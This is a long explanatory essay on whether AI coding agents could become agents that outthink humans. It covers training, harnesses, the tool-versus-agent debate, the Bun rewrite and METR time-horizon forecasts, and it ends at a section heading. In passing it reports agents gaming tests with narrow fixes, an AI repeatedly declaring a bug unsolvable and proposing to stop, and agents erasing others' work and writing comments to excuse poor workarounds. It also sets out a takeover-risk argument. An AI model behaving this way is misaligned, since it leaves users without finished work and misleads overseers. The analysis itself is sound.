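# Could AI built as a coding tool become an agent that outthinks humans?

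## The question and the argument in six premises

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and repair computer programs to meet a goal set by the user. Programmers use them to fix bugs, add features and clean up old code, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI compete to sell them. People who know these systems well disagree about whether they are software products with a limited use or an early stage of agents that will think better than humans. Some who expect such agents fear that they could end human control over the future or cause human extinction.

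In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the operating system Linux, tracked down a fault in a graphics driver that was handing out reserved storage as if it were free video memory. He credited an AI with much of the "grunt-work" in a note that Willison (2026) quoted. The AI had said several times that the problem was unsolvable and that they should just write a report about it, but when Torvalds pushed, it kept adding debugging code and analysing the results. A month earlier, in a message that Willison also quoted, Torvalds had stated the general view: "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, similarly reassures workers that agents and chatbots are simply instruments for getting a job done (Fortune, 2026).

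Jack Clark, by contrast, puts the chance at 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code is one of the products in question. His estimate appears in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026), a reprint from The Economist. In the same article, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI safety, compares pursuing such systems to flooring the accelerator on a motorway with closed eyes.

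Huang and Clark both have a commercial interest in AI, so their standing in the industry is weak evidence. Torvalds and Clark could both be right, because Torvalds describes a system working under a stubborn expert, while Clark forecasts where development will lead. A panel of 75 experts under Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, found that different views of AI risk often stem from different expectations about how fast capabilities will advance, what society will do to limit the risks, and how well that will work. Identifying which expectations divide people here requires knowing how a coding agent works.

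### From text prediction to a coding agent

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and do tasks. The network has many simple computing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. Nobody writes the rules of grammar or programming into the network.

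The example is a small bug in an online shop that shows ten products per page. To find the number of pages, the shop's program divides the number of products by ten and drops the remainder. With 101 products, it gets 10 pages instead of 11, so the last product never appears.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words and symbols. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is a correct version of the shop's program and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, the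 penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If a change in the weights raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.69. From text of every kind, the network learns whatever regularities help it predict the next token, including how programmers round up a division.

Pretraining rewards likely text, though, and likely code can be wrong. Plenty of programs on the internet count their pages badly.

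Reinforcement learning addresses this. The model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards whatever earned reward. The reward can come from human judgements of the output, but these are slow and costly to collect. Many coding jobs are verifiable tasks, meaning a program can check the result, which is cheaper. Suppose the developer has the model produce eight repairs for the faulty shop program and runs tests on each. Three repairs pass and score 1, and five fail and score 0. In one common method, the training software subtracts the group's average, 0.375, from every score, which gives the passing repairs +0.625 and the failing ones −0.375. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the passing repairs more likely and the steps in the failing ones less likely. Nobody has to read the repairs, so the developer can repeat the exercise across a vast number of bugs.

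The test is also the weak point. If it covers only the number 101, a repair that returns 11 for 101 and changes nothing else earns full reward.

Public benchmarks use the same format. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes one, SWE-bench, in which a model receives a real open-source program and a real bug report and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to near the top of the scale in two years.

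A model with this training still only turns text into more text. An agent takes a goal, chooses its own steps, acts through software and adjusts to the results. An ordinary program around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffolding, turns the model into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness in OpenAI's Codex works. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the folders it may change, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command for the computer to run. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a message with no tool request.

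In the shop's case, the user types that the last product is missing. The model first responds with a command to search the program for the code that counts pages, and the harness adds that code to the prompt. The model then edits the code to divide as before and add one, and the harness runs the tests. With 101 products the program now gives 11 pages, but an older test fails because 100 products also give 11 pages, and the last one is empty. The harness adds the failure message to the prompt. The model's next edit adds nine to the number of products before dividing by ten, so that 101 becomes 110 and gives 11, while 100 becomes 109 and gives 10 once the remainder is dropped. Every test passes, and the model reports the fix to the user, who never saw the first edit or asked for it to be corrected.

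Willison defines coding agents by this cycle, as systems in which a language model writes code and tools run or test it in a loop. Yet little in the cycle is specific to code. Bolin's sample list of tools includes web search and a weather service as well as the command line, and a harness with access to a laboratory instrument would run the same cycle. The cycle can also run for a long time, since a single request may lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each result lengthens the prompt, and the model can only process so much at once. Before the prompt reaches that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

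### From autocomplete to runs of several days

The first widely known product of this kind was a coding assistant, which suggests or writes code while a person directs each step. GitHub launched a preview of Copilot in June 2021 that suggested whole lines or functions as a programmer typed (GitHub, 2021). From 2023 programmers also copied snippets from chatbots. Agents that edit and run code themselves followed in 2025, with Claude Code in February and the command-line version of Codex in April. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* includes a post by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who merged 259 changes in thirty days with a model from late 2025. Claude wrote every line, in runs lasting "minutes, hours, and days at a time".

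The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, reported that most experts still thought AI could not carry out multi-day projects alone. That judgement is now out of date. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes coding agents that worked through more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing over several days and produced a playable first-person shooter without human intervention. By November, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) advertised the company's strongest generally available model as able to work for days on ambiguous engineering problems and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

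An agent can run for a long time and still produce bad work. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, looked into cases where developers had apparently let agents run with no intervention, and concluded that the code was probably broken without its owners knowing. Gorman uses mutation testing, which plants faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. If the tests miss the faults, passing them is weak evidence that the code works, and an agent that stops when they pass will stop too early. Hu's system partly answers this objection by separating the tests that agents run while building from an independent evaluation. Gorman's objection concerns reliability and doesn't undermine the fact that agents now run for days, whereas Copilot in 2021 completed a programmer's line of code.

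### Three readings of "only a coding tool"

Someone who calls such a system only a coding tool may be describing what the vendor sells it for, what the developer trained it on, or what it can do. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and the argument over risk depends on which one they mean.

A vendor's description is a poor guide to a model's ability, because a product is a model plus whatever the company has built around it. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, ran on the same underlying model as the company's Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The two differed in their limits, with Fable 5 passing certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. A customer who asked one of those biology questions might have concluded that Fable's model was poor at biology, when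 Opus 4.8 had written the answer. Sales descriptions can also overstate ability. Gorman's broken programs show that a product advertised as working unaided for days may still produce faulty work.

The leading coding products are trained on more than code. Even for the model behind the 2021 Copilot, GitHub said only that the training data had a much larger concentration of public code than its predecessor's, which suggests that it included other material too. The models behind current agents learn from text on nearly every subject and get extra practice on tasks that a program can check. Even a complete list of the training material would not establish what these models can do, because practice at one kind of task may or may not improve performance at another. Researchers call such an improvement "transfer", and only experiments can show how much of it occurs.

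That leaves ability, which has to be measured. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a hard programming test. It also reports 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, and 64.9% on a simulated robotics test where the model's predecessor scored 27.6%. The model can therefore do more than code. These scores do not show that practice at coding produced the other skills, because a developer can train a model on science or robotics directly. The sceptic's best position is therefore to predict that reliable, unaided work will stay confined to software and a few similar fields.

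### The argument

The worry about coding agents needs more than their present abilities. It runs through six premises:

1. Coding systems are becoming agents.
2. The work they can do unaided will keep growing.
3. Their ability will reach beyond code, by transfer or by AI research automation.
4. The result will outthink humans.
5. Outthinking humans brings power.
6. Such an agent may use that power harmfully.

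If all six premises are true, the product that repairs a shop's page count is an early stage of something that poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the last premise uses the word "may", the conclusion is only that there is a danger worth taking seriously. Someone can accept the argument and still think a good outcome is more likely.

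A critic can reject the argument at any premise. Torvalds's debugging session fits the premise that coding systems are becoming agents, but the AI kept declaring the problem unsolvable, which gives some reason to doubt that the work AI does unaided will grow without limit. A critic may also expect steady growth in the length of task that AI completes, which researchers call its time horizon, but deny that this will ever produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans and human groups across nearly all kinds of thinking. A brilliant system might still lack money, machines or anyone's permission to act. A powerful one might do what people want, so the last premise needs some reason to expect misalignment, the pursuit of aims that developers and users did not intend.

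Someone who gives each of the six premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at a 53% chance that all six are true, including harmful use. At 70% per premise, the figure is 12%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how small disagreements about each premise can lead to a large disagreement about the danger.

Premise 3 differs in structure from the others because either of two routes is enough to make it true. The first is transfer, in which a model that has learned to trace why a page count fails gets better at tracing why a clinical trial or a supply chain fails. The second is AI research automation, the use of AI to develop better AI, which does not require transfer. Building a model is largely a programming job, so if coding agents take over much of it, developers can build new models faster and train them directly for law or biology. Taken far enough,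 this becomes recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. To refute the premise, a critic has to rule out both routes, because an experiment that found no transfer at all, for example, would still leave research automation possible.

Anthropic reports that people still hold a large advantage in judgement, such as choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, and concedes that today's training methods may be unable to teach it. Reinforcement learning has little feedback to work with here because the worth of a research direction may take years to become clear, while a test can check a page count in a fraction of a second. If AI can't learn this judgement, that could hold back both transfer to open-ended work and the automation of research. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving.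 It adds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so agents without good judgement would still speed up research while people chose the direction.

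## Tools and agents

Claude Code and Codex choose their own steps and run commands, which suggests that coding systems are becoming agents. But the word "agent" covers several properties, and a system can have one without the others. A thermostat can run a boiler for years unsupervised, but its maker fixed every step in advance. A chatbot can choose every flight and hotel for a holiday without being able to book them.

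### Four properties that come in degrees

Choice of steps is about who decides how to do a job: the system, the user, or the developer who wrote fixed instructions beforehand. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents higher on a similar scale when the user supplies less input and the developer writes less of the code. A programmer using Copilot in 2021 had already decided what to write, whereas the agent in the shop example chose every step after the user's complaint.

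Running time is how long the system works before a person steps in. It differs from the time horizon, which measures a task by how long a skilled human would need to do it. An agent may finish a day's human work in twenty minutes. Running time also depends partly on product design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five versions of a research agent handling the same request, about generative AI's effect on the American economy. The user's role differs between versions, but the model's ability stays the same.

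An AI acts on the world when it changes something outside the conversation. Reading a file changes nothing. Editing a program does, but the user can usually undo the edit. Sending an email or making a payment is hard to undo.

We can measure a system's persistence by blocking its route to a result and seeing whether it finds another. A satnav that recalculates after a missed turn has a little persistence. In Torvalds's debugging session, the AI kept giving up, and Torvalds supplied most of the persistence. Persistence is a property of behaviour, so observing it doesn't establish whether training has given the system aims of its own.

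*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares systems as different as a Waymo car and the Go program AlphaGo on four scales: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It notes that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. Generality matters to the wider argument, but a system can be an agent without it. A self-driving car only drives, but it chooses its steps, acts and copes with obstacles. An agent can also be under human control. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), no working system is yet fully autonomous, in the sense of performing all tasks without oversight. The premise therefore has to mean that coding systems are moving up these four scales, because it would be false if it meant that they had reached the top.

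### The debate over "tool AI"

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) is a well-known source of the idea that powerful AI could remain a tool. It explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky then helped run, would not recommend the institute, a research charity that warned of catastrophe from superhuman AI. One objection was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent.

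Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. He described the difference between a tool and an agent using two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would score highest on some measure P, given existing data D. The tool then shows the user A, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries A out. Because the tool isn't instructed to bring anything about, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. Almost all existing software could run this way, and he thought, without great confidence, that intelligence itself involves scoring the options before acting on any of them. If so, programmers could build a superhuman system and leave out the instruction to execute.

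The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that the data already exist. A map is complete before the driver asks for a route, but much of the information about a bug appears only when someone runs the program. The agent in the shop example made its first repair, ran the tests, and only then learned that the repair failed for 100 products. A tool that displayed its best guess would have displayed the wrong repair. Karnofsky anticipated part of this problem, suggesting that a tool could have a few safe actions for gathering data and that programmers could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. Coding assistants became agents in a similar way, gaining permissions one at a time.

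Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that displaying an answer is harder than it sounds. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of positions that nobody could read. A more powerful system might propose a DNA sequence for a cancer drug, and no human could check the reasoning. The designer would then want the system to choose an explanation that people can follow, which requires a way to score explanations. If the score depends on how good the outcome sounds to the user, a comforting falsehood may score highest. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval. Cars correct skids without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could confirm them.

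His examples of ordinary software are strong, but the argument about explanations assumes a system that searches for the message with the best effect on its reader. Google Maps doesn't do that, and neither does a language model that has only been pretrained, which produces likely text whatever its effect. The problem does arise when developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, because a pleasing but wrong answer can then score higher than a correct one that people dislike. So the argument applies to some tools, but Yudkowsky did not show that it applies to every powerful one.

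In 2016 the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that people would choose agents over tools. Branwen's reasons were that agents are more useful, because a person who has to approve each step is slow and expensive, and that they learn better, because they can choose which data to gather, which experiments to run and where to use computing power. Competition would then push the makers of tools to turn them into agents.

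The claim about learning is weaker than the claim about usefulness. Language models gained much of their breadth by predicting text they did not choose, which is a very passive way to learn. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, fits Branwen's account better, but it came after the models had gained that breadth. Choosing where to use computing power is also a limited kind of agency, since a program could do it without acting on anything outside itself. The claim about usefulness has an exception where a single error could be ruinous, because a buyer may then gladly accept the delay of human approval.

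Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted far more of the case for powerful AI than most sceptics do. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected AI to automate every human task, including AI research, and to reach superhuman levels, but he denied that this requires a single general agent. People value AI for the jobs it does, and no single job needs every ability. AI can also build new services. A growing collection of services, each delivering a limited result with limited time and resources, could therefore cover everything a general agent would offer. In Drexler's example, a superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of psychology and chemistry and still only translate.

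In this picture, agents are one kind of product among many, and people still make the important decisions. Drexler thought people would have to hand over tactical control where decisions must be made quickly, as in missile defence or financial trading. Strategic decisions leave time to think, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also give a person excellent options to choose from.

Drexler's argument is weakest on how systems become general. He expected breadth to come from combining many specialised systems, and said a single general agent would be harder to build and would depend on conceptual breakthroughs. Language models removed much of that difficulty. One model can now translate, plan and write code, and a developer can turn it into an agent by adding a harness. Some people also want more than a bounded service. For example, an owner may want an agent to make money by any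 legal means it finds. Drexler saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought people would probably build general agents unless someone prevented it.

### Four cases

The definitions are easiest to test on cases where people disagree about the label. In July, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) described the largest such case, the translation of a program called Bun into the programming language Rust.

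| Case | Choice of steps | Running time | Action on the world | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The programmer's, apart from the wording | Usually a second or so | None until the programmer accepts the text | None |
| An agent fixing one bug | The agent's, towards the user's goal | Often minutes | Edits files and runs tests | Tries again when a test fails |
| The Bun rewrite | Sumner's for the plan, the agents' for the code | 11 days, with frequent supervision | Writes and runs a whole program | Loops until every test passes |
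| A coding agent doing office work | The agent's, towards the user's goal | Minutes or hours | May change records and contact people | Depends on whether anything reveals a failure |

Autocomplete is a tool by Karnofsky's definition because it calculates some text and displays it. The bug-fixing agent already falls outside that definition, though its user can read the whole repair in a minute.

Bun runs and packages programs written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Fable 5 to translate it from Zig to Rust. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account also promotes his employer's product, but it is unusually specific about who did what. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing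 so kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of those mistakes. Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, which the team would never have spent.

He made the large decisions himself, which were to have the agents translate everything at once and keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. One copy wrote a piece of code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong.

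The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first complete draft took about two days, and nothing in it worked. In further loops, the agents fixed the compiler errors and then the failing tests, until the full suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were actually running and merged the new version 11 days after the work began. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, since fixed, and removed 128 old ones.

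Sumner spent most of those days watching the loops and changing them when they went wrong. Two minutes into the full run, some agents disrupted one another by using commands that set aside or erased uncommitted work, so he had those commands forbidden. Later the agents began adding long comments to excuse poor workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the comments stopped within hours. Instructions weren't enough to keep some of Bun's own tests from using too much memory and disk space, so he set hard limits, but the machine still crashed several times.

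Sumner chose the strategy, and the agents chose nearly every line of code. Much of their persistence came from loops in which ordinary software kept returning failed tests to them, as Torvalds had kept sending his AI back to its bug. That makes the whole arrangement more of an agent than any single copy of Claude within it. The conditions were also close to ideal, because the old program already defined the right behaviour and more than a million automated checks could detect a departure from it.

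Office work rarely has such checks. Suppose a manager asks a coding agent to match a month's invoices to the company's bank records and chase whatever is missing. The agent writes a short program that compares the invoice amounts with the bank's file and lists the mismatches in a spreadsheet, then drafts an email to each supplier. These steps resemble those of a bug fix, but if the program pairs two invoices for the same amount with the wrong payments, no test fails, and a supplier who has been paid receives a demand. Persistence can do harm here as well, because an agent that keeps looking for a match may settle for a false one.

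### Why code reaches almost any software

The agent in the invoice example doesn't need a bookkeeping product, because it can use the command line, a single tool that runs whatever program the agent names or writes. A developer could never build a separate tool for every task, such as checking a calendar or editing a spreadsheet, but the command line replaces most of those tools.

Code can control most software. Many programs take typed commands. Others store their work in files with a published format, so a short script can change a spreadsheet without opening the spreadsheet program. Online services often have an application programming interface, a set of requests that other programs can send, for example to fetch payments or book a meeting. If a service has only a website, a script can control a browser to fill in forms and press buttons. If no program exists for a task, the agent can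 write one, as it did for the invoices.

The label "coding agent" therefore describes a method better than a field of work. Drexler's translator can be bounded by its output because it produces only translations, but an agent that runs code has no such natural boundary. Its limits include access and skill. A script can normally do only what the account running it may do, so an agent without the company's bank password cannot make a payment. Some websites block automated visitors, and physical work needs a machine that software can control. Skill also limits an agent, since being able to open an accounting program doesn't make it a good accountant. But an employer who gives a coding agent an ordinary office worker's accounts has given it most of the worker's means of acting through a computer.

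### What has happened since 2021

Branwen's prediction about usefulness has held up well in programming, where customers have moved from autocomplete to agents. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 study. Current products can also work through a queue of tasks or start on a schedule. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* calls this "management by exception" because the person steps in only when something fails.

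Ordinary use is much less dramatic. In early 2026 the median turn in Claude Code, meaning the work between a user's message and the next pause, lasted about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic figures quoted in the newsletter Latent Space. The median had barely changed in months, but the longest runs had grown. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that their running time nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, which Anthropic suggests may be because many new users joined and people returned from holiday projects to narrower office tasks. These figures predate Fable 5 and probably understate how long the longest runs last now.

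The rise was smooth, with no jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers from this that existing models could already work more independently than people let them. Users' habits fit that inference. New users let Claude Code act without asking permission about 20% of the time, and the share more than doubles with experience. Experienced users also interrupt it almost twice as often. They watch for trouble instead of approving each step, much as Sumner did.

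Karnofsky was right that an AI could still either display its suggestions or carry them out. The same model can propose a command and wait for approval, or run it immediately, and the difference may be a single setting. But he was wrong to treat the tool as the default, at least for programming, because many users change that setting to let the model run commands immediately once they trust the product.

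Present practice is closer to Drexler's picture than the word "agent" suggests. The Bun rewrite was divided into bounded jobs, with separate systems to write, criticise and correct the code. Drexler had recommended adversarial checks of this kind, but he also held that the checkers need to be truly different from one another. Sumner's were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same errors. Most importantly, people still set the tasks, grant the permissions and decide what to accept. Sumner decided to rewrite Bun and merged the result himself.

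But that control is looser than it was with Copilot. Nobody can read 1,300 lines a minute, so Sumner read samples and judged the process that produced the rest. Drexler expected people to keep strategic decisions because they would gain little by giving them up. The approval figures suggest that this protection depends on how much time human control takes, since programmers have been giving up each kind of check once it took more time than it seemed to save.

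## How much work AI can do without help

Programmers who stop checking each step trust the agent to finish the job properly. Whether it does depends heavily on the size of the job. An agent that nearly always fixes a one-line bug may rarely complete a week-long project. The second premise is that the work agents can do unaided will keep growing, so testing it requires a measure of size that applies to both kinds of job. The most widely used is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures the size of a job by how long a skilled person would take to do it.

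### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, began with 170 tasks that software could score, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules shown only through examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to achieve a thirtyfold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

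METR then timed professionals on most of the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and earned bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, so a model that succeeds half the time is closer to human performance than it sounds.

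Next, METR ran each model about eight times on every task, in a harness that gave it the same tools as the people, and recorded how often it succeeded. Success falls as tasks get longer, so the last step is to fit a curve through the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The fitting procedure picks the values of h and b that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the inner bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of b sets how steeply the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. Logarithms to base 2 count doublings, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty.

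A model with h = 4 hours and b = 0.6 has a 35% chance of success on an eight-hour task, which is one doubling past its horizon. For an 80% chance (p = 0.8), the inner bracket times b must equal ln 4, or 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than the horizon. Halving four hours 2.31 times gives about 48 minutes, so a model with a four-hour horizon is 80% reliable only on tasks of under an hour. For 99% reliability, the limit is little more than a minute.

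Real models have shown gaps of this size and larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

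An AI with a two-hour horizon completes about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again therefore helps with some tasks but not others. The long tasks METR has in mind are jobs like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

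### How fast the horizon has grown

Across 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Of the 31 failures they examined from a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. Such repetition caused only 2 of the 32 failures from o1, a later model, but 16 came from abandoning the task too early.

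Better recovery from mistakes matters most on long jobs. An agent that takes 100 steps, with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each, finishes 37% of the time. If it catches and corrects half of those errors, it finishes 61% of the time. Alternatively, it can take on jobs twice as long and still finish 37% of them.

Growth then sped up, and METR had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the set and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By the time of its February progress report (2026), models could complete nearly all of the revised set too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly every task, the few it fails determine the estimate. Harder tasks are expensive to prepare, because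 timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that, on new, harder tasks, the time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. They did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Although models are still weaker on tasks that are hard to score, Kinniment and colleagues found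 that they are improving on these too.

Forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, public models would reach a working month in a little over nine months, in the second half of 2027. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would need about 18 months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 22 months at the faster rate or 43 at the slower one. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add more time. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues found, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later, which is another 8 months at the faster rate or 16 at the slower one.

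In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR extrapolated that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Even at the slow rate, doubling every seven months, the horizon would now grow from 27 hours to one month by mid-2028, earlier than METR first expected.

This growth may not continue. METR compared curves on the data up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR couldn't usefully fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and METR had seen no slowing. So the data don't rule out that growth will level off, and they don't show when it would. One possible cause is that spending on reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than total spending on computing once it makes up a large part of that total.

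### A score for everything, without equal units

Time horizons come mostly from software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score. It uses a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit the actual results. Suppose models A and B do about equally well on an easy test, and model C clearly beats B on a hard test that A never took. The index will then rank C above A, although the two have no test in common.

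The best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI calculated a version of the index with some of its own tests and found that its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two versions use different benchmarks, and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI is moving faster than the field.

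A steady gain of 14 points a year on the index looks exponential on METR's time-horizon scale. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, notes a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains why nobody can settle which picture is right. No measure of AI has units in which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer. If a model goes from never making a scientific breakthrough to occasionally making one, the change may be enormous, while going from occasionally to often may matter much less. Yet a benchmark could record the first change as one point and the second as forty. Lewis accepts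 that scores can roughly rank models but objects to claims about size, such as that a new model was a big leap or that progress is exponential.

The objection also applies to time horizons. Hours are equal units of time, but going from a one-hour horizon to two may take more or less improvement in ability than going from 20 hours to 40. An hour does have a practical meaning that an index point lacks, because an employer knows what a day's work is worth. The second premise is about the amount of work, so it doesn't depend on a perfect scale of intelligence, though it does depend on the hours on the chart resembling hours of real work.

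The index can also hide differences between fields. Epoch AI looked for a recent speed-up in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Many tasks in both fields are easy to check, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, which much real work lacks. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task messier, such as a scarce resource, a novel situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Their longer tasks had 3.2 of these features on average, and none had more than eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. In the largest group of tasks, each extra feature lowered the success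 rate by about 8 percentage points, after accounting for the task's length. If that held for messier work, an agent would be very unlikely to write a good research paper, but METR had no tasks messy enough to check.

AI's improvement looked better than its absolute success rate. On tasks of under an hour, its success rate rose by about 40 percentage points over roughly two years, and it rose as much on the messier half of those tasks as on the cleaner half.

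Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He considers the tasks contrived and the group of people METR timed too small and drawn too heavily from its own circle. The messiness results support him on how far agents are from doing whole jobs. Bias in the human times matters less for the growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but they would double just as often. The growth rate would be wrong only if the bias changed with the length of the task. That could happen, because knowing a project's history probably saves more time on a week-long task than on a ten-minute one.

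METR has measured how much time familiarity with a codebase can save. When it gave contractors real problems from its own software, they took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents performed in line with the contractors' times and worse than the staff's times predicted. METR therefore advises people to read a "two-hour task" as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

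### What OpenAI's agents finish

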